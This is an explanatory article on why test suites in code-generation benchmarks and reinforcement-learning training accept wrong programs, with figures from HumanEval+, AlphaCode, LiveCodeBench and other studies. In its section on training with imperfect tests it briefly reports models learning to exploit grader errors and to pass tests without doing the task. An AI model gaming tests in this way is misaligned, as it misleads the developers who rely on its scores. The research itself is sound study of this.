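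Across a whole benchmark, programs that pass on later attempts are also more likely to be wrong than those that pass earlier. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval by treating 58% of the problems as easy, with a 0.87 probability of a correct program on each attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a probability of 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. In this model, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Among problems that need a second attempt, 42% of the programs that then pass are wrong, and on the third attempt 58% are. Most easy problems pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where wrong programs are far more common. If the model kept sampling until something passed on every problem, its observed score would be 100% and its true score 72%.

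This matters most when bugs do a lot of harm. In the same example, if a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to give up after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues repeated the exercise with real samples from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was never more than five attempts, even though they ignored the cost of computing time. For some models and levels of harm, the best number of attempts was zero.

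Those models are now old, and better ones need fewer attempts, but any f above zero still produces the ceiling. Iyengar's more recent method, SPLIT, tries to plan around it. SPLIT estimates the error rates from a small set of samples whose correctness is already known, then decides how many samples to draw and how strictly to check them. Across several benchmarks, the best version of SPLIT for each came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

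In one of Iyengar's experiments, a language model judged an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified and discarded those it considered doubtful. With one attempt per task, this filter lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and had no other attempts to replace them with.

### Training on imperfect tests

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several programs for each problem, software runs the tests, and training makes programs like the passing ones more likely. Wrong verdicts therefore reinforce bugs that the tests miss and discourage correct code that they reject.

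Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this with the same f and r. A correct program earns the reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability f, and the difference between these probabilities is again Youden's J. When J is positive, the model improves, but more slowly than with perfect tests. When J is zero it doesn't improve, and when J is negative it gets worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the same turning point at J = 0.

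In theory, then, random errors only delay learning, but real training runs have a limited budget, so a delay can lower the final result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of attempts at a problem. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final result by less than 1 percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. At 20%, the uncertainty is wide enough that the loss could be nearly 3 points.

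That paper's title is more optimistic than its design justifies. The researchers drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, which they acknowledge does not represent persistent blind spots. A real test suite that misses a bug will miss it on every attempt, so the errors don't average out.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied real wrong verdicts by training one small model (1.5 billion parameters) in two ways on 250 MBPP tasks. One version earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems.

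Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% contained real bugs, while many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty. The bugs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. So the leaky tests gave a misleading measure of progress but did little measurable harm to the model. However, the runs were short and the models small, and a stronger model might find more of the gaps in the tests.

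Results can be much worse when the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with known answers and built specific errors into the grader. Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In another experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving because almost everything it wrote earned the reward. A different pattern of false acceptances reduced performance almost to zero, even though the error rate was very low at the start.

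In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Models sometimes also learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

Sound tests matter even more when training rewards speed as well as correctness, because a wrong program can be fast by skipping part of the work. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to a set of 2,723 competition problems before training models to write faster code.

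A developer who watches only the training reward may not notice any of this, because the reward rises whether the model is learning to write correct programs or ones that merely pass the tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during such training is not, in general, enough to detect the accepted errors. Finding them requires a separate check of whether the rewarded programs are correct.

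## Why do test suites miss edge cases, and how can their strength be measured?

Most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A function that takes a list of any length has an unlimited number of possible inputs. A test suite can therefore include only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a wrong program passes if none of the tested inputs exposes the error.

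### What a sample of tests can show

If testers drew inputs at random, they could calculate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a program fails on a share θ of all inputs. The chance that it passes N random tests is (1 − θ)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for θ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/N).

With 8 tests, about the average for HumanEval, the bound is 31%, so a program that fails on nearly a third of its inputs could still pass every test by chance. Liu, Xia and colleagues extended HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). With 764 random tests, the bound is 0.4%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

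The formula doesn't carry over directly to real suites, because people choose the tests instead of drawing them at random. HumanEval's tests were written by hand. Liu and colleagues produced most of theirs by altering a smaller set of inputs from ChatGPT, so many of the tests resemble one another. A chosen test can be much more or much less useful than a random one.

The faulty largest-number function starts its running maximum at 0, so it fails on lists that contain only negative numbers. If each list has ten numbers, and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, only one list in 1,024 is entirely negative. A suite of 764 random lists would miss the fault 47% of the time. One entirely negative list is enough to expose the fault, but a tester who thinks only of positive numbers will never write it.

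A failure rate also depends on how often users enter each input. *Choosing Tests*, a university course page, distinguishes statistical testing, which imitates users' inputs to estimate reliability, from defect testing, which is meant to break the program. A defect-testing suite may be very good at finding bugs without giving any estimate of how often users would run into them.

### When would passing the tests be proof?

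*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) illustrates the limits of testing with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years on the computer at Dijkstra's university. (At a billion a second it would take about seven months, but going from 27 to 32 bits would make it take 1,024 times as long.) The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but every one had to be right because nobody knew which ones users would ask for. Testing only a sample might miss whole classes of critical cases.

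Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His argument applies to programs with too many inputs to try, when the tester ignores the program's internal structure. It doesn't apply to a function whose only input is a single byte, because a tester can try all 256 possible inputs. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about the program's structure.

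Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, asked what it would take for a limited set of tests to be conclusive. They looked at the rule for choosing tests rather than at any particular suite, and defined two properties, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates in logical notation:

- A rule is reliable if all the suites it allows give the same verdict on the program. Either they all pass or they all fail.
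- A rule is valid if, whenever the program has a bug, at least one of the suites it allows will fail.

If a rule is both valid and reliable, a single passing suite that it allows proves that the program is correct. If the program had a bug, validity means that at least one suite the rule allows would fail, and reliability means that all the others would fail too.

Three rules for testing the faulty largest-number function show that a rule can have one property without the other. "Use any two lists that contain a positive number" is reliable, because every such suite passes, but not valid, because none of them exposes the bug. "Use any two non-empty lists" is valid but not reliable, because some pairs expose the bug and others don't. "Include a list of only negative numbers" is both reliable and valid.

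You can see that the third rule works only if you already know about the bug. If the function instead crashed on lists of more than a thousand numbers, the same rule would be unreliable. The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) reports Howden's 1976 proof that no computable rule can guarantee both properties. It also reports Weyuker and Ostrand's objection that the properties aren't independent. If a rule is not valid, the program has a bug that none of the allowed suites reveals, so they all pass, which makes the rule reliable. Every rule therefore has at least one of the two properties for any given program, so having just one is of little use.

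Bougé describes testing under this theory as a special case of proof. Running the tests is easy, but proving that the rule was good enough is hard. Research has since mostly turned to practical but imperfect rules.

### Who knows the right answer?

Goodenough and Gerhart also assumed that someone can decide, for every input, whether the program behaved correctly. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if this is impossible or impractically hard. One example is a program written to calculate something nobody knows.

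*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an ideal oracle, which always gives the right answer but is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. A real oracle is "sound" relative to this ideal if it accepts only correct behaviour, and "complete" if it accepts all correct behaviour. In general, no oracle can be both.

Their survey sorts 694 publications by where the answers come from:

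| Source of the answer | Publications |
|---|---|
| A formal specification that software can check | 317 |
| Something else that exists already, such as an earlier version of the program | 245 |
| Obvious signs of failure, such as a crash | 76 |
| No automatic oracle, so the aim is to reduce human effort | 56 |

A benchmark's reference solution belongs in the second row. When none of the automatic sources is adequate, a person has to decide the correct output. Generating inputs automatically therefore solves only half of the problem. Software can produce a million unusual inputs overnight, but each one also needs a correct output to check against. That output is often hardest to determine for edge cases, such as when a function must return the largest number in an empty list.

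### How testers look for edge cases

Testers can't try every input, so they group inputs that the program should handle in the same way into classes and test at least one input from each class. For the largest-number task, the classes might include lists with mixed signs, lists of only negative numbers, lists with one element, and lists whose largest number comes first or last.

Bougé describes the assumption behind this method, which comes from Weyuker and Ostrand. A class is uniform if a program that is correct on any one of its inputs is correct on all of them. If every class were uniform, one test per class would be enough. But uniformity depends on the program as well as the specification, and the tester may not know how the program works.

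HumanEval's problem 58, for example, asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The original tests had common elements such as 2, 3 and 4, which happened to come out in order, so the function passed. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. The specification gives a tester no reason to single out 8, which comes before 1 because the standard version of Python orders a small set of small numbers roughly by their remainders after division by 8.

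Testers also concentrate on boundaries, the values where the required behaviour changes. Suppose children under 12 should travel free, but the program checks for "at most 12" instead of "less than 12", so 12-year-olds travel free too. Tests with ages 5 and 40 pass. Only age 12 exposes the mistake, so a careful tester tries 11, 12 and 13. For lists, the usual boundaries are zero, one and two elements.

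Combinations of settings are harder to test because each added option multiplies their number. A program with 20 on/off options has more than a million combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of options, which here takes only eight well-chosen tests, but these can still miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once.

Even simple combinations of inputs are easy to overlook. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to write test suites from specifications. One application had a command that had to accept several file paths, and the researchers made a faulty version that ignored the second path. One agent caught the fault by testing the command with two paths, but another tested it with only one and missed the fault.

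None of these methods helps with a requirement that nobody has thought of. Suppose a leap-year function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It is right for 2023 and 2024 but wrong for 1900. The code has no line about century years for a tester to notice. If the specification also omits the rule for century years, only someone who already knows it will think of trying 1900.

### Coverage

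The most common way to measure a suite's strength is coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts the lines that run, and branch coverage counts the directions taken at each decision.

Tests can fully cover the faulty largest-number function without exposing its fault. On [1, 3, 2], the running maximum starts at 0, rises to 1 and then to 3, and stays there when the function reaches 2. This one test runs every line, includes both outcomes of the comparison, and makes the loop both repeat and finish, so it reaches 100% line and branch coverage. It passes, and so does a second test on [5], which adds no coverage.

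Adding the test [-2, -1] exposes the fault but leaves coverage unchanged at 100%. The faulty line runs in every test but causes a wrong result only when all the numbers are negative.

A stricter measure, path coverage, requires tests for every route through the program. Frankl and Weyuker (1988) point out that this is usually infeasible, because a program with a loop has infinitely many routes. Even covering every route doesn't prove a program correct, as Goodenough and Gerhart had shown with their own examples. In the faulty function, [0, -1] and [-2, -1] take the same route, skipping the update each time. The function returns 0 for both lists, which is correct only for [0, -1].

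Coverage also does not reveal missing code. The tests for 2023 and 2024 cover all of the faulty leap-year function, even though it lacks the century rule. Benchmark makers can also measure coverage only on programs they already have, usually the reference solution. A model may write a program with extra branches that the tests never enter.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on these copies, called mutants. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

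Here is a correct largest-number function, for non-empty lists of whole numbers:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

These are five possible mutants and what two suites do with them:

| Change | [1, 3, 2] and [5] | With [-2, -1] added |
|---|---|---|
| Start `best` at 0 | survives | killed |
| Leave the last element out of the loop | survives | killed |
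| Replace `>` with `<` | killed | killed |
| Never update `best` | killed | killed |
| Replace `>` with `>=` | survives | survives |

The first mutant is identical to the faulty function. It survives the two original tests, which shows that the suite needs a test using a list without positive numbers. Adding [-2, -1] kills both this mutant and the second one, which returns -2 for that list.

The last mutant replaces the running maximum even when the new number is equal to it. This doesn't change the result, so no test can kill the mutant. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. Of the other four mutants, the original suite kills two and the larger suite kills all four, so the mutation score rises from 50% to 100% while coverage stays the same.

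### How well do the scores predict fault detection?

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by AI agents, states the common view that coverage is a weak guide to fault detection and that mutation testing is a better one. The evidence mostly supports this view, although researchers have long disagreed about how to measure it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, each with 628 to 7,947 tests written by its developers. They drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from these tests, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

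The correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of mutants it kills was always lower among suites of the same size than among suites of mixed sizes. This correlation is 1 when ranking suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With all sizes mixed together, it was between 0.79 and 0.95. Larger suites tend to run more code and kill more mutants anyway. When only suites of the same size were compared, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, and to about zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times.

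They also measured how thoroughly each suite checked the code it ran, by counting only the mutants in that code. For the database HSQLDB, with suites of all sizes pooled, those that ran more of the program tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants they reached (a correlation of −0.35).

Stricter kinds of coverage were no better. One requires testing every combination of the true-or-false conditions in a decision, so a decision with ten conditions needs 1,024 tests. It ranked the suites in nearly the same order as plain line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage to find undertested code, but not as a target.

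Six years later, Holmes co-wrote a critique of this kind of experiment, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers add tests to cover a feature or catch a bug, and the suite grows as a result. They don't set a number of tests and then pick them at random. Size and coverage are so closely linked that holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation.

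Measuring only whether a suite catches one particular bug also limits how high the correlation can go, because the outcome is yes or no. The limit drops when nearly all suites catch the bug or nearly all miss it. One real bug could be detected by 23 of the 6,068 available tests. Random suites containing a tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time, so even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.56. This limit undermines a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs when suite size was fixed. It doesn't affect the 2014 coverage results, which measured the share of mutants killed rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

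Chen, Gopinath and colleagues ran a different experiment on 231 real bugs in Java programs. They built suites from the developers' tests, considering one test at a time. In one version they kept a test only if it added coverage, and in the other only if it killed a mutant that the suite had not yet killed. Among suites of equal size, selecting tests by coverage worked at least as well as selecting them by mutants, and both worked better than random selection.

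But coverage stopped being useful much sooner. Once the tests had run every reachable line, only surviving mutants gave a reason to add more. Most suites that killed every killable mutant could still detect the real bug, whereas suites that only reached full coverage lost much of that ability. The best method was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants.

This fits the largest-number example, where coverage reached its maximum after one test, and explains why coverage is little help in judging suites that are already thorough. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that mutation score had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. Nearly all the suites had close to 100% coverage, so coverage varied too little to predict mutation score well.

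*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) repeated the older studies using tests written by language models. Most kinds of coverage predicted moderately well which models' suites would catch real bugs, provided the models had written the tests from correct code. When the code already contained the bug, the correlation was weak however the researchers measured it. A likely reason is that a test written from faulty code can run the faulty line and record its wrong output as the expected answer. Mutation scores had a moderate correlation with bug detection, about 0.5, when the results were averaged for each model, but a weak one when the results were combined another way. Mutation scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but much less useful for judging whether a particular suite will catch a particular bug.

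### Where mutation scores mislead

Equivalent mutants are the best-known weakness of mutation testing. No program can identify all of them, and checking by hand is slow and error-prone. Many researchers therefore assume that any mutant the full suite fails to kill is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this and discarded 9,630 of the 27,565 mutants for Apache POI, or 35%.

Treating every mutant that survives the full suite as equivalent hides the gaps that mutation testing should reveal. If the full suite for the largest-number task were [1, 3, 2] and [5], the mutant that starts at 0 would survive, the researchers would discard it as equivalent, and the suite would score 100%. Researchers can use a score calculated this way to compare smaller suites with the full one, but not to tell whether the full one is any good.

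A score also depends on which faults the software inserts. Some mutants are so badly broken that almost any test kills them, and including more of these raises the score without making the suite stronger. Simple rules for making mutants, such as swapping one comparison sign for another, can't guarantee that a mutant breaks a particular requirement. Egashira and colleagues had AI agents write mutants that each violated one requirement of the specification, then refine them to change as little else as possible. After the refinement, 73% of the mutants were each killed by exactly one test in the reference suite, up from 32% before. A suite has to check many separate requirements to score well on mutants like these.

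Mutants still resemble the program they came from, and a model may make a mistake that none of them contains. A programmer might start the running maximum at −1,000, thinking this is low enough. The function then passes the suite that killed every killable mutant in the table ([1, 3, 2], [5] and [-2, -1]), but wrongly returns −1,000 for [-5000].

A bad test can also raise the mutation score. The correct function above crashes on an empty list, while the mutant that starts at 0 returns 0. A test that requires the crash would kill that mutant and raise the original suite's score from 50% to 75%. But the specification doesn't define the result for an empty list, so the test would also reject some correct programs. A mutation score measures how well the tests distinguish the reference solution from altered copies of it, including differences that the specification allows.

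## How many wrong solutions to short programming problems pass the tests?

Mutants are artificial mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a test suite catches language models' mistakes. A more direct method is to recheck programs that passed, more strictly, and count the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval in 2023 and found that about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests failed their larger suite.

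### How EvalPlus adds tests

The tool EvalPlus starts by showing ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and a few existing tests, and asking for inputs that might expose a bug. Three versions of this prompt produce about 30 inputs per problem. ChatGPT is good at writing inputs that need a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But asking it for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive.

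EvalPlus makes the rest by altering these first inputs according to their data type. It changes a number by adding or subtracting 1. It changes a list by removing, repeating, inserting or replacing an item, and it changes text in much the same way. EvalPlus adds each valid new input to the pool and can alter it again. The target was 1,000 extra inputs per problem, with a one-hour limit.

Some altered inputs are invalid for the problem, such as a negative number where the input should be a length. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input conditions by hand for 83 of the 164 problems (for example, n must be greater than 0), and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them. Without these conditions, correct programs could fail the new tests on inputs outside the specification, such as the empty list in the largest-number task.

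EvalPlus grades a program by running it and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, a form of differential testing. It also limits the program's time on each test to 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's time, whichever is longer, so some programs that fail may be slow rather than wrong.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has a mean of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6. The median rose from 7 to 982.5, but one problem still has only 12. (The 9.6 includes four problems whose original suites try more than 100 random inputs each. Without them the mean is 7.3.)

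### Two bugs the original tests missed

ChatGPT's faulty solution to problem 58 sorts the common elements of two lists and then puts them in a set. A tiny change to one of the original tests exposes the bug. That test uses the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and the function correctly returns [2, 3, 4]. With an 8 added to the second list, the function returns [8, 2, 3, 4] in standard Python. The HumanEval+ test that caught the bug uses [6, 8, 1] for both lists, and the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

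In problem 124, the mistake is in the reference solution. The task is to decide whether a date is valid, and the reference solution handles the 30-day months like this:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The programmer meant to reject days below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python groups "and" before "or", so this line rejects day 31 in every month, and the function wrongly rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposes the error. If EvalPlus had kept this reference solution and added that date as a test, it would have rejected every correct program and accepted programs with the same bug.

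Liu and colleagues avoided this by rewriting all the reference solutions. Comparing the new versions with the originals revealed 18 defects in the originals, equivalent to 11% of the problems. Ten were logic errors like the one in problem 124, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were programs that ran too slowly on inputs of reasonable size. Adding tests to a benchmark therefore also requires checking its reference solutions, because a previously harmless error in a reference can cause the new tests to reject correct programs.

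### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows results for five of them when each wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. The counts and the last two columns follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that had passed |
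|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 6% | 13% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 26 (15.9%) | 20 (12.2%) | 23% | 4% |

Half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed the original tests, but only 4% of InCoder's did. A passing program from InCoder was still more likely to be wrong, because InCoder wrote 144 wrong programs and GPT-4 wrote 39.

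The paper's headline result is that the new tests reduce pass@k "by up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are relative reductions, which are easy to mistake for percentage points, and 28.9% is the largest at pass@100. InCoder's fall from 15.9% to 12.2% is a relative reduction of 23% but only 3.7 percentage points. The largest fall in percentage points at pass@100 was 11, for CodeGen-2B, which went from 66.8% to 55.8%.

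The paper also reports that better tests changed the ranking. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two models with freely available weights, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on HumanEval+. However, WizardCoder led by only two problems and Phind by six. When Liu and colleagues instead estimated pass@1 from many random samples, the three models ranked in the same order on both suites, with Phind first and WizardCoder last. Weak tests can reorder models, but these results are thin evidence that they did so here.

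HumanEval+ is also imperfect. A program can pass hundreds of similar tests and still be wrong, and a faulty new test can reject a correct program, as Zhang found with the extended tests for MBPP.

### Sixteen tests that nearly match 764

Running 764 tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for small subsets that work almost as well. They chose tests in three ways: to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, to detect the same mutants (copies of the reference solution with small bugs added), or to catch the same wrong programs written by models. The third method left out programs by the model being graded, so that its mistakes could not influence the choice. Each small suite also includes the original HumanEval tests.

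| Test suite | Mean tests per problem | GPT-4 score | ChatGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen for branch coverage | about 11 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen for killing mutants | about 11 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen for catching other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| All three combined | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

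The full suite exposed 20 wrong programs from GPT-4. The coverage suite caught 4 of them, the mutant suite caught 9, and the suite based on other models' mistakes caught 16. The combined suite caught 17. The coverage suite missed most of them because tests can run every branch without triggering the bug, as in the largest-number example.

Other models' mistakes are a good guide for choosing tests because different models often fail on the same inputs. But this method requires a large suite and a collection of wrong programs to start with. A stronger model may also make mistakes that none of the older ones made. The combined suite missed three of GPT-4's wrong programs that the full suite caught, though it matched the full suite exactly for StarCoder, a much weaker model.

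A formula in Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, helps explain why most of the 764 tests add so little. If each test has a chance d of exposing a wrong program and the tests were independent, n of them would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. But similar tests tend to succeed or fail together. If the average correlation between them is ρ, then n tests are worth only about

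m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the chance of catching the program is roughly 1 − (1 − d)^m. With d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, 40 tests are worth about 8 and catch 84% of wrong programs. A thousand tests are worth about 10 and catch 89%, which is also the limit for any number of them. If the 40 tests were independent, they would catch more than 99.9%. The formula is an approximation, but when Ma and colleagues added random tests to contest problems, the detection rate did level off below 100%.

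### Contest problems

Programming contests set harder problems than HumanEval and limit how long a program may run. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, from DeepMind, reports how often wrong programs passed the tests in three collections. The team had a one-billion-parameter model attempt each HumanEval problem 200 times, each APPS problem 10,000 times and each CodeContests problem a million times. For each collection, they randomly chose 50 problems where at least one program had passed the tests, then read one passing program for each problem.

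| Collection | Mean tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are rough because each row has only 50 programs. The 30% for HumanEval is 15 programs, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The 4% for CodeContests is two programs, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%.

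The team produced the extra CodeContests tests by altering existing inputs, such as by changing numbers slightly or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems from the validation and test sets if there were fewer than five hidden tests, old and new combined, or if all the hidden tests had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass such tests. Part of the drop from 62% to 4% therefore came from removing badly tested problems.

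The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the problems, doesn't show a test in full if it is longer than about 400 characters, so the collection lacked the largest inputs. One Codeforces problem in the paper allows strings of up to 100,000 characters and gives the program two seconds. An algorithm whose work grows with the square of the length needs about 40,000 steps for a string of 200 characters and 10 billion for the longest one. It would exceed the time limit only on the long string, and the new tests were unlikely to include one because altering short inputs mostly produces other short inputs.

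Later contest benchmarks use larger test suites. *OJBench* (2025) grades each program on every available test, after finding that more tests lowered the scores of all its models, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some newer collections rely on tests written by language models, with mixed results.

Even the official test suites that contest sites use to judge human competitors let some wrong programs through. For *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for 106 problems from the Japanese site AtCoder, then ran these tests on 20,375 submissions that the site had accepted. One agent exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%).

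These are minimum figures, because Xie and colleagues counted a failure only if it passed several checks. Independent accepted solutions had to agree on the right output, and a separate program had to confirm that the problem statement allowed the input. The checks removed 125 of one agent's findings because the expected output was probably wrong, 123 of them on a single problem. Across all five agents, they removed another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem statements rule out. People then reviewed 203 of the remaining findings and overturned none.

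The official tests still caught 1,136 wrong submissions that the first agent's tests missed, so the agents' tests are useful as an addition to the official ones but not as a replacement.

### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming contest problems, and its builders used language models to help generate many of the tests. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium-difficulty problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

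They also wrote stronger tests for 101 AtCoder problems in LiveCodeBench. With these tests, the tested models' average pass@1 fell by 9.56% in relative terms, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. With 40 tests per problem, the LiveCodeBench suites caught 79% of wrong programs written by people, and the new suites caught 93%. But the new suites caught every known wrong program on only 30% of the problems.

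A more recent check found far fewer errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts bugs into correct programs, asks models to repair them, and checks the repairs with the tests from each program's original benchmark. For LiveCodeBench programs, 216 repairs that had passed the tests and differed from the reference solution were submitted to LeetCode. It rejected four, or 1.85%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.7%. In a separate check, experienced Python programmers read 100 passing repairs and found no errors.

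For comparison, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives a rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch on LiveCodeBench, "in a sample of 101 examples", and attributes it to Ma and colleagues. No whole number of programs out of 101 comes to 6.5%, so the sample was probably 101 problems with several programs for each. Ma and colleagues' 2025 paper uses 101 shared problems but gives the relative fall of 9.56% instead, so the 6.5% is best treated as a rough figure.

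### Why the rates differ so much

All of these rates are shares of passing programs, so they depend on how often the model was right. A repair starts from a program that is correct except for the inserted bugs. If the model changes only a few lines, it has little chance to add a new mistake that the tests miss. The four rejected repairs contained more unnecessary changes on average than the accepted ones, which fits this explanation, but four is too few to be sure.

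The AlphaCode figures, by contrast, come from a small model that made up to a million attempts at hard problems, and one passing program was enough to make a problem eligible for the check. As with any pass@k score at large k, many of the problems counted as solved had been passed only by wrong programs. This is probably the main reason the HumanEval rate was 30% for AlphaCode and 14% for GPT-4's single attempts.

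The rate depends on problem difficulty even within the same collection and with the same judge, as the gap between 20% and 40% on LeetCode shows. Studies also use different standards of correctness, since some count slow programs as failures and others don't. A judge's hidden tests can miss bugs too. If LeetCode's tests have gaps like AtCoder's, the true rates are higher than those measured with them.

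A benchmark's false acceptance rate varies, so a reader can't correct every score by subtracting the same figure. The 1.85% applies to repairs by recent models and would be far too low for a weak model that solves hard problems by making thousands of attempts.

### Does this still matter when models pass nearly everything?

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that the leading models now score at least 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard in September, with 90.52%. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard.

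When a model scores near 100%, wrong programs that pass the tests can add only a few points to its score, but they can still make its failure rate look much lower than it is. If the tests never reject a correct program, the observed failure rate is the true rate multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The original HumanEval tests accepted about half of GPT-4's wrong programs. With the same f, a model that scores 95% would actually fail on about 10% of the problems, not 5%.

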